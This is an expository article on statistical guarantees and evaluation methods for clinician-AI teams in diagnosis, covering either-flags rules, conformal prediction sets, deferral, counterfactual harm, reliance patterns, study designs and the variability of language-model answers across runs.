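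Some guarantees follow from how a team combines its answers and hold for every patient. Others are probabilities, and a 90% probability can apply to all of a hospital's patients, a group of them or one person. Four methods provide guarantees of these kinds: an alarm rule, prediction sets, deferral to a person and limits on counterfactual harm.

### Flagging a case if either component flags it

The simplest method takes a yes-or-no flag from the clinician and another from the AI system, and flags the patient if at least one is yes. If the patient has cancer and either the clinician or the AI catches it, the team catches it too. This holds for every patient and requires no calibration data or assumptions about how accurate the clinician or the AI is.

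If the team flags a patient whenever either component does, its loss for a patient with cancer is $\min(h_i, a_i)$, no worse than the better component's, as required in each case. For a patient without cancer, the loss is $\max(h_i, a_i)$, because a false alarm from either component becomes the team's false alarm. The rule therefore meets the per-case requirement for misses only. Flagging a patient only when both components do would meet it for false alarms only, because the team would then miss every cancer that either component missed.

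Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of the cases with a condition and raise a false alarm on 5% of the others. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of the cases with the condition (0.2 × 0.2), so together they detect 96%. Neither raises an alarm on 90.25% of the other cases (0.95 × 0.95), so the combined false alarm rate rises to 9.75%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 cases, of which 1% have the condition.

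| | One monitor | Either flags, independent errors | Either flags, error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Missed | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 495 | 965 | 730 |

If the errors are independent, the rule finds 16 more cases and raises about 470 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra case. Total errors rise from 515 to 969, so the pair fails the average-level test if all errors count equally. It passes only if a miss is more than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

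Correlated errors reduce both the number of extra cases found and the number of extra false alarms. If the correlation between the monitors is $\rho$ for misses and also for false alarms, the rule finds $16(1-\rho)$ more cases and raises about $470(1-\rho)$ more false alarms, so there are still about 29 more false alarms for each extra case. The ratio is worse if the monitors miss the same cases but raise different false alarms. If their misses coincide completely and their false alarms are independent, the hospital gets about 470 more false alarms and finds no additional cases.

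The promise also depends on when people record their answers. If a clinician sees that the AI has cleared a scan and drops her own suspicion before entering it, there is no flag for the rule to preserve. The promise also covers only the flag, not how staff respond to it. The share of flags that are real falls from 14% with one monitor to 9% with two independent monitors, and staff may start to ignore the flags.

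### Prediction sets

When a question has many possible answers, an AI system can give the clinician a short list. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer with a probability the user chooses. It needs a trained model, a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, and calibration cases that have reference answers and that the model did not train on. Hullman and colleagues describe the common version, split conformal prediction, which has three steps.

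1. Score each of the $n$ calibration cases by how badly the model did, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The promise is

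$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ is the new patient's record, $C$ the list and $Y_{\text{new}}$ the right diagnosis. Statisticians call this probability *coverage*. The proof needs only that the new patient is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that the order in which they all arrived carries no information. Her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. The model can be poor, in which case the lists will be long.

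The promise fails if the cases are no longer exchangeable, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. The promised error rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital usually has only one. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives bounds on the true error rate for a single set. With 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal error rate of 10%, the simplest bound gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 13.9%, and a sharper version lowers this to about 12%.

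A more serious limitation is that the promise is an average over patients. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 45% of the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is then the promised 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). But among 10,000 patients, 550 of the 1,000 wrong lists go to the 1,000 patients in the smaller group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, remark that a patient with inaccurate information takes no comfort from another patient's highly precise prediction. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that wrongly describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

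### Why the promise cannot hold for each patient

Suppose a hospital wants lists of possible diagnoses with 90% coverage for each patient separately, given everything on her record, without assuming anything about how records relate to diagnoses. Vovk proved that any such method gives nearly useless lists. Every possible diagnosis, however implausible, has to be on the list at least 90% of the time, so with 16 possible diagnoses, the average list has at least 14.4 entries. For numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, the predicted range is infinitely wide at least 90% of the time.

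The reason is that a detailed record almost never recurs. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that every patient whose record is within a tiny distance of this patient's has a particular diagnosis, such as a rare lymphoma. If the distance is small enough, the calibration cases will almost certainly include none of these patients, so the method will produce the same lists in both worlds. In the second world, this patient's list must contain lymphoma at least 90% of the time, so it must do so in ours too. The same argument works for every other diagnosis.

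The proof does not apply when records recur. A triage form with six tick-boxes has only 64 possible results, so a hospital can calibrate on earlier patients with the same result. If we assume that similar patients have similar risks, coverage for each patient can also become approximately right as the data grow, but this guarantee depends on how well the assumption holds.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. A hospital can meet it by setting overall coverage at 99.5%. Even if all the errors, 0.5% of patients, fell in a single group of 10%, that group's error rate would be 5%. However, the predictions become much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude approach without assumptions about the data. The requirement also covers arbitrary collections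 of unrelated patients, which nobody needs to protect as groups.

### Coverage for groups named in advance

The hospital can still make a useful promise if it names the groups beforehand. For groups that do not overlap, Vovk's method compares each new patient only with calibration cases from her own group. In the example with 95% and 45% coverage, the small group would get longer lists and the large group shorter ones, and both would have about 90% coverage. The hospital can also define the groups by diagnosis. The lists then include cancer for at least 90% of the patients who have it, and "no cancer" for at least 90% of those who do not, so the hospital can control the two kinds of error separately.

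Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the promise to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 65. For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of groups, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}}) \mid X_{\text{new}} \in G\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

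The upper limit matters because excess coverage means longer lists than patients need. With 20 groups and 20,000 calibration cases, a group that makes up 5% of patients gets between 90% and 92% coverage. With 2,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula no longer rules out lists that contain nearly everything.

Even this promise applies only to the groups on the hospital's list. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to three groups that may each have 90% coverage (women, people over 65 and people with diabetes), while coverage for diabetic women over 65 is far lower. The hospital could add diabetic women over 65 as a group, but each added group loosens the limit, and this one has fewer patients to calibrate on.

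Recent work accepts this compromise and tries to improve it. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes equal coverage across predefined groups as the pragmatic choice, because exact coverage for each individual needs assumptions that often fail. In simulations with overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found accurate coverage within groups for its own method and one competitor, while split conformal prediction did worse. Hospitals that use prediction sets can use the software accompanying *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) to measure how uneven their coverage is. All of this still depends on stable conditions, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantees may not hold when the data shift and that coverage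 in deployment can fall below the nominal level.

### Leaving some cases to a person

An AI system can also decline to answer and leave the case to a person. This requires a measure of the AI's confidence and a threshold below which cases go to the person. Raising the threshold lowers the AI's error rate on the cases it decides, but leaves more cases for the person.

Suppose an AI system would make 800 errors on 10,000 scans and a clinician working alone would make 1,000. The table shows what could happen as the hospital raises the threshold.

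| Scans the AI decides | AI errors | AI error rate | Clinician's errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 0 | 800 |
| 8,000 most confident | 260 | 3.25% | 300 | 560 |
| 6,000 most confident | 120 | 2% | 500 | 620 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The AI's own error rate is lowest when it reads 6,000 scans, but the team makes the fewest errors when the AI reads 8,000. Deferring another 2,000 scans to the clinician avoids 140 AI errors but adds 200 of hers. The team's total depends on her error rate on the scans she receives, which may be hard for her too. If she made 600 errors instead of 300 on the 2,000 scans the AI is least certain about, deferring them would bring the total to 860, more than the AI would make alone.

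The hospital can promise that the AI will be wrong on about 2% of the scans it decides, if future scans resemble those the hospital used to measure the rate. This is an average over 6,000 scans, and the chance of error can differ from scan to scan. Some scans may belong to a small group that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. A calibrated probability is sure to hold for each individual case only when it is exactly 0 or 1, which is the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem.

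The AI's confidence also shows only where the AI is weak, not whether the clinician knows anything more. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for cases that an expert can distinguish but algorithms cannot. They divide the cases into subsets within which the predictions of every algorithm in a chosen class have at most a negligible covariance with the outcome. Within each subset, they fit a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing in that subset, the regression gives the expert's prediction no weight.

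For any algorithm $f$ in the class and any subset $k$, they prove that

$$\text{error}_k(\text{expert regression}) + 4\operatorname{Cov}_k(Y, \hat{Y})^2 \;\le\; \text{error}_k(f) + 2\varepsilon,$$

where the errors are squared losses, $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the largest covariance that counts as negligible. The expert can be worse than the algorithms overall and still improve the predictions in one subset.

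They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the reference answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms agreed in flagging 148 of the patients (29.6%). The radiologists recognised between 19.0% and 47.6% of the healthy patients in this group as healthy. The algorithms recognised none, so a hospital that used several of them to check each other would have found no disagreement about these patients.

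Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients. This is true by their measure, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is zero for any algorithm that gives everyone the same answer. The radiologists' advantage is less clear when errors are counted. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without, so the algorithms made 42 errors, all false alarms. The radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, including 17, 29 and 7 missed cases. Handing these patients over to the radiologists would hardly have changed the number of errors, and it would have replaced some false alarms with missed cases.

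The radiologists' readings did contain information. Of the patients the first radiologist flagged, 79% had the condition, compared with 49% of those the same radiologist cleared. A hospital could use such readings to decide whom to examine first, but they would be a poor reason to send the cleared patients home. The radiologists in the study saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who can examine the patient may have more to add.

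### Limits on counterfactual harm

A clinician who must choose a diagnosis from a prediction set will be wrong if the set omits the right one, even if she would have been right alone. *Counterfactual harm* is an error that the person would not have made without the AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) separates such errors from ordinary ones by splitting each cell of the usual table of outcomes. For example, a cancer that the clinician misses with the AI but would have found without it is a counterfactual false negative.

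Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, try to limit how often this happens before anyone deploys the system. They study systems in which the expert must choose from the list. The reason for this restriction is that people in a large earlier experiment did worse when they could choose answers outside the list, as De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. They gained fewer correct answers by going outside lists that omitted the right answer than they lost by going outside lists that contained it.

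A person can answer a case for the first time only once, either with the AI or without it, so any estimate of harm needs an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues offer two such assumptions.

- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: if an expert would pick the right answer from a long list, the same expert would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert is right alone and the list leaves out the right answer, so a hospital can calculate it from unaided answers. No experiment can verify this assumption.
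- *Interventional monotonicity*: for a given case, experts are on average at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list. An experiment can check this, but it gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and the list omits the answer. The upper end adds all the cases in which the expert is wrong alone and the list includes it.

The range is often wide. If experts working alone are wrong on 23% of cases and the lists almost always contain the right answer, harm could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 23%.

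Under the stronger assumption, the procedure resembles conformal prediction. The hospital collects $n$ calibration cases with the experts' unaided answers, counts the harm that each possible threshold would have caused, and accepts thresholds for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{H}_n + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{H}_n$ is the share of calibration cases harmed and $\alpha$ is now the highest acceptable rate of harm. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may harm at most nine of them. The promise is that harm will affect no more than 1% of cases on average, if the new cases and the experts' behaviour resemble those in the calibration data.

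Straitouri and colleagues tested this on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset contained 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, and the other contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used prediction sets. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The procedure usually kept the harm below the chosen limit, often by ruling out thresholds that would have been acceptable. On the first dataset, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to satisfy it. The harm figures in the main experiments depend on the assumption that no one can verify, and labelling photographs of everyday objects is very different from medical diagnosis.

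In an example from De Toni and colleagues, the list of diagnoses that gives an expert her highest accuracy also harms some patients. A patient has one of three conditions, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can tell the second and third apart perfectly but confuses both with the first. Alone, she is right 49% of the time. Her accuracy is highest, at 60%, with a list that leaves out the most likely condition. Without the list, she would have recognised that condition in a third of the patients who have it, and now she recognises it in none, so the list harms about 13% of all patients. It helps 24%. Conformal prediction would never produce this list, because it adds diagnoses in order of probability, starting with the most likely.

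In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the clinician first lists possible diagnoses. The AI then removes some and adds others, using one threshold for diagnoses she proposed and another for those she didn't. The hospital sets the first threshold on past cases in which her list contained the right diagnosis, and the second on cases in which it didn't. It can then promise that the AI will rarely remove a right diagnosis and that it will often add one she missed. Suppose her lists contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, the AI keeps it 98% of the time, and the AI adds it in 60% of the other cases. The final lists then contain it for 94.2% of patients. But she cannot know which promise applies to the patient in front of her, because that depends on whether her list contains the right diagnosis.

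A hospital that will not accept losing a right answer from a clinician's list can let the AI add answers but not remove them. For every patient, the final list then contains the right answer whenever the clinician's list did, and no calibration is needed. This works like the either-flags rule, except that it produces longer lists instead of more false alarms. The guarantee covers only the list, so the clinician may still be misled into choosing one of the AI's additions.

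Calibrated limits also depend on people continuing to behave as they did before. Noorani and colleagues note that clinicians may change their lists once they learn what the AI is good at. They therefore adjust the thresholds after each case, which requires a prompt reference answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated exchanges between a person and an AI, and limits total harm without assuming constant behaviour. If the adjustable threshold starts at zero and moves in steps of 0.1, its proof implies that the harm rate can exceed the target by at most about 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 rounds, or 11 points over 100. This guarantee covers the running average, so a patient who arrives while the thresholds are still adjusting may be less well protected.

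Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to the concept itself. In their example of three options for treating tuberculosis, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that used the same test to compare each new version of its software with the previous one could likewise end up with something worse than no software. This can happen when errors differ in severity, as they do in medicine, but not when decisions are simply right or wrong, because the share helped minus the share harmed then equals the change in accuracy. Comparing every version with the unaided clinician, as Straitouri and colleagues do, avoids this problem but still treats all errors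 as equally bad.

### What a clinician could tell a patient

Of the four devices, as hospitals would normally use them, only the either-flags rule lets a hospital promise something about a single patient. With the others, the hospital can promise a rate, which a patient can take as her own risk only if nothing else on her record changes it. The table gives each promise in words a clinician could truthfully use, with the figures from the examples.

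| Device | What the clinician could say | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Either-flags rule | "If the software or I had flagged your scan, we would have called you back." | This patient |
| Prediction set | "Nine in ten of these lists contain the right diagnosis." | The average patient |
| Prediction set calibrated by group | "Nine in ten do for women over 65." | A group named in advance |
| Deferral | "The software is wrong on about 2% of the scans it decides." | The average decided case |
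| Limit on counterfactual harm | "Using the software makes us wrong where we would have been right in at most 1% of cases." | The average patient |

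## How case-level errors are measured

To find out which right answers a team discarded, an evaluator needs four entries for every case: the person's answer without the AI, the AI's answer, the final decision and a reference answer. Ferrario and colleagues point out that collecting labels to check accuracy is often fairly easy. Evaluators who study complementarity must also record the interaction, including any answers that the person or the AI revised.

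### Eight patterns of right and wrong

When every answer is either right or wrong, the clinician's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can combine in eight ways. The table gives Campagner and colleagues' name for each combination, with counts for the two teams from the earlier example, which were each right on 94% of 10,000 scans. Team A kept more of the clinician's right answers.

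| Clinician alone | AI | Final | Name | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 500 | 700 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 100 | 300 |
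| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 400 | 200 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 8,500 | 8,500 |

An average adds up the four rows that end in a right decision, so it doesn't show how the cases are spread across all eight. For example, it would stay the same if a team corrected 50 errors that the clinician and the AI shared but overturned 50 right answers on which they agreed.

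Some studies record only the advice and the final decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes how such studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Team A would then have 400 cases of over-reliance, although in 300 of them the clinician was wrong before she saw the advice.

### What a team needs to beat both components

Write $p_{101}$ for the share of cases in which the clinician was right, the AI wrong and the final decision right, and so on for the other patterns. Subtracting each component's accuracy from the team's leaves

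$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = (p_{101} - p_{010}) + (p_{001} - p_{110}),$$
$$\text{team} - \text{clinician} = (p_{011} - p_{100}) + (p_{001} - p_{110}).$$

Campagner and colleagues' most general theorem is that the team passes the average-level test exactly when both lines are positive. If the final decision always follows the clinician and the AI when they agree, $p_{001}$ and $p_{110}$ are zero and two conditions remain. *Human correction* requires $p_{101} > p_{010}$, meaning that the clinician must be right more often than wrong when she overrules the AI. *Algorithmic correction* requires $p_{011} > p_{100}$, meaning that the AI must be right more often than wrong when she defers to it.

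If the AI is more accurate than the human, human correction implies algorithmic correction. The AI's higher accuracy means that $p_{010} + p_{011} > p_{100} + p_{101}$, which rearranges to $p_{011} - p_{100} > p_{101} - p_{010}$. Human correction makes the right-hand side positive, so the left-hand side is also positive, as algorithmic correction requires.

A clinician can accept good advice and reject bad advice more often than not, and still leave the team less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose she takes the AI's answer on 400 of the 700 scans where only the AI is right, and keeps her own on 280 of the 500 where only she is right. The team is then right on 9,180 scans and the AI alone on 9,200. Human correction fails because she correctly overrules the AI on 280 scans but wrongly overrules it on 300.

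### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues apply these conditions to data from seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. Readers can also use the published counts to work out the oracle's accuracy and how clinicians acted when they disagreed with the AI.

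| Study | Readings | Clinician | AI | Final | Oracle | Own right answers kept against a wrong AI | Right advice taken after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 840 | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding potential, colonoscopy | 5,149 | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 4,480 | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 34% |
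| Spinal X-ray | 288 | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 64% | 77% |

The last three teams passed the average-level test, by about 9, 2 and 3 percentage points. All seven teams fell short of the case-level benchmark, by 7 to 17 points. Algorithmic correction held in every study, so the AI helped the clinicians. Human correction failed in the first four studies, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

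Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that clinicians can come to depend on a much stronger AI and stop catching its errors. That may happen in practice, but their counts do not show it. In the four studies where the team failed, clinicians kept 85–91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 64–90% in the three where it passed. The failing teams rarely took good advice. In the knee study, 238 errors came from rejecting a correct AI and 21 from accepting a wrong one. In three of the four failures (all but the small-bowel study), the team would still have lost to the AI if clinicians had kept every right answer when the AI was wrong.

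Even if clinicians' behaviour stays the same, a more accurate AI makes it harder for them to improve on its answers overall, because it leaves fewer errors for them to correct and more right answers for them to overrule by mistake. To show that an AI's accuracy changes what clinicians do, researchers would have to give comparable groups of clinicians AI systems of different accuracy.

The ranking also changes if evaluators count the right answers that clinicians abandoned. Clinicians changed a right first answer to a wrong final one in 3.6% to 7.3% of readings in the three studies that passed, and in 1.4% to 2.5% in the four that failed. The teams in the passing studies changed their answers more often, which helped more patients but also harmed more.

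The analysis behind these figures is not a controlled validation, as Campagner and colleagues say, and some counts do not match the study descriptions. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would give 84 readings, not 288, and 12 radiologists reading 120 knee scans would give 1,440, not 1,548. The largest gain comes from the smallest and least clear dataset. In the colitis study, final decisions had a net gain of 70 correct readings over first answers, and 37 of the 70 came from readings where the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. A second look at the video could have produced some of the gain without any AI.

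### Asking for an answer first

The simplest way to get all four entries is to record a first answer and then show the advice, but this changes the process under study. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to check each for 33 findings. One group saw the AI's output from the start, while the other had to enter provisional findings first.

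The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their provisional findings. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If a hospital measures reliance by asking for an answer first but then shows the AI's output from the start in daily use, it should expect its clinicians to follow more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, than they did in the study. Asking for an answer first could also explain part of the low uptake of good advice in the seven clinical studies, which all used this method. A hospital that plans to keep the two steps in daily use avoids this mismatch between study and workflow.

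### Reading the same case twice

In a *crossover* study, the same reader judges each case once with the AI and once without, in random order, with a break in between so that she forgets the case. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists each read 658 cases both ways, with a four-week break, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The reader's skill and the difficulty of the case are the same within each pair.

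The break between readings lengthens a study and can lead to participants dropping out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants did not return after 28 days. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found breaks ranging from one week to six months, and four studies that reported no precaution against readers remembering cases.

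Case-level effects are hard to measure because people do not always give the same answer to the same case twice. Suppose a reader judges each case once without the AI and once with it, is right 90% of the time, and ignores the AI completely. If her errors on the two readings were independent, she would go from right to wrong on 9% of cases and from wrong to right on another 9%, so the AI would appear to harm some patients and help others. Most readers probably miss some of the same hard cases both times, which would make the true figures lower. Evaluators can measure how often answers change without the AI by having readers judge some cases twice unaided, and then attribute only changes beyond that level to the AI.

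Harmful patterns are also rare. If the correction opportunity is 5%, a study with 200 cases contains only about ten in which a clinician could correct the AI. Researchers can add cases that the AI gets wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this by showing nine readers some scans with false AI findings among the others. Researchers must then reweight the error counts to estimate error rates for ordinary patients. Readers who see many AI errors may also become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

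Another design never shows a reader the same case twice, so readers can't be influenced by memory of a case and don't need a break between readings. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers shared 45 cases, and three different readers read each case, one without AI and one with each of two AI systems. This allows a fair comparison of averages, but when the assisted reader is wrong about a case and the unassisted reader is right, the reason may be a difference between the readers rather than the AI.

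### How many people a trial could have harmed

A randomised trial assigns some patients to clinicians who use the AI and others to clinicians who do not. It can take place under ordinary working conditions, and it identifies the average effect. But each patient gets only one decision, made either with the AI or without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that the trial therefore cannot show what the same patient's outcome would have been in the other group.

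Suppose the error rate is 10% without the AI and 8% with it. Let $x$ be the share of patients harmed (right without the AI, wrong with it), $y$ the share helped and $z$ the share whose decision is wrong either way. Then

$$y + z = 0.10, \qquad x + z = 0.08.$$

The trial does not determine $z$, which could be anything from 0 to 0.08. If $z$ is 0.08, the AI harmed nobody and helped 2% of patients. If $z$ is 0, the AI harmed 8% and helped 10%. Both are consistent with the trial's results, however many patients took part.

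For error rates $e_0$ without the AI and $e_1$ with it, the limits are

$$\max(0,\ e_1 - e_0) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(e_1,\ 1 - e_0).$$

The lower limit holds because $x = y + (e_1 - e_0)$ and $y$ cannot be negative. The upper limit holds because everyone harmed received a wrong decision with the AI, so $x \le e_1$, and would have received a right one without it, so $x \le 1 - e_0$. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) applies these limits separately within groups of patients and adds up the results. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest range possible given all the information recorded before treatment.

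One useful way to group patients is by whether the AI was right. A hospital can group control patients this way too by running the AI on them without showing its answers to their clinicians.

| Errors, as a share of all patients | Without AI | With AI | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 3% | 5% | 2% to 5% |
| AI right | 7% | 3% | 0% to 3% |
| Total | 10% | 8% | 2% to 8% |

The overall error rate fell, but it rose among patients for whom the AI's advice was wrong, so the AI must have harmed at least 2% of all patients. If correct advice never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the upper limit on the share of patients harmed falls to 5%.

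Evaluators can also test the team against both benchmarks if the AI runs in the control group with its answers hidden from clinicians. The formulas use the clinician's unaided answer and the AI's answer for the same patients, both from the control group, and the team's average loss, from the group that uses the AI. Evaluators need a clinician's answers with and without the AI on the same case only to count the eight patterns or the people harmed.

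### Missing and disputed answers

Every design depends on the reference answer, which is sometimes unavailable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts learn whether a defendant misses a hearing only if they release him. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. If outcomes are known for 70% of cases and the AI is wrong on 10% of those, its error rate over all cases could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

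To narrow this range, evaluators often assume that people with the same record have the same risk whether or not the court releases them. This assumption is doubtful when the judge can see things that are not on the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible results in that case, and needs an assumption of this kind to obtain exact ones. Some methods instead use differences in leniency between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the idea that a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter one would detain, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing.

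*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from two other problems. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the outcome that matters, as re-arrest is for reoffending. The decision may also change the outcome. If an AI system correctly warns of a complication and a doctor prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

Treatment can make a patient's natural recovery impossible to observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies such patients after cardiac arrest. It scores predictions against the outcome when that is certain and against experts' guesses when it is not. This brings more patients into the evaluation, but for the added patients it measures agreement with experts, who may share the treating clinician's errors.

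Missing reference answers distort comparisons less than they distort error rates. If a hospital takes a biopsy whenever the clinician or the AI flags a scan, it never finds the cancers that both missed, so everyone's accuracy looks too high. But it has a reference answer for every scan on which they disagree. Those scans determine the correction opportunity, the override risk and the oracle's advantage over the better component. If the team never contradicts an answer on which the clinician and the AI agree, those scans also determine whether the team passes the average-level test.

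Experts on a panel can disagree with each other. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, between 10 and 13 radiologists had labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half had reported it. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult images. An answer counted as an error on such an image may be a reasonable minority opinion.

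Random label errors can have little effect on the correction opportunity and the override risk. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label makes right answers count as wrong and wrong answers count as right. If 2% of the labels on the 10,000 scans were wrong at random, the correction opportunity would go from 500 to about 504 and the override risk from 700 to about 696. The number of scans that both get wrong would rise more, from 300 to about 464.

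Biased labels are worse. If the panel sees the AI's answers and wrongly adopts them on 100 of the 500 correction scans, the correction opportunity falls to 400 and the override risk rises to 800. The AI's measured accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, and the clinician's falls from 90% to 89%. Evaluators can avoid this by using a panel that sees neither the AI's answers nor those of the clinicians in the study.

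### AI systems that change their answers

The AI systems discussed so far gave one fixed answer per case, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 checked five times in one day whether a document about a glucose meter met a testing requirement. The model concluded once that the document met the requirement, once that it did not, and three times that it could not determine the answer.

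Averages over a whole test can hide variation between runs on single questions. *LiveClin* (2026) found that models' overall accuracy on clinical cases barely changed across three runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compared runs question by question and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score in all five runs on 81% to 85% of questions in one set and 71% to 73% in another, depending on how the model obtained its evidence.

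Variation between runs matters more when the AI acts. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through 50 tasks in a test version of a hospital record system, five times each with identical inputs. At a setting that allows random variation, a small open model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 22, the benchmark failed every run, so the scores did not reflect the differences in orders. Larger models may vary less, and the study does not claim that its rates apply to them.

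Some evaluators therefore report how often a system succeeds on all of several runs. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time. If it always gets the same cases right, it succeeds on all five of five runs for 92% of cases, but if each run has an independent 92% chance of being right on every case, that falls to 66%. The score depends on the number of runs, so scores from five runs cannot be compared with scores from three. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which does not have this problem. Neither figure measures accuracy, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that consistently wrong answers can create a false impression of reliability.

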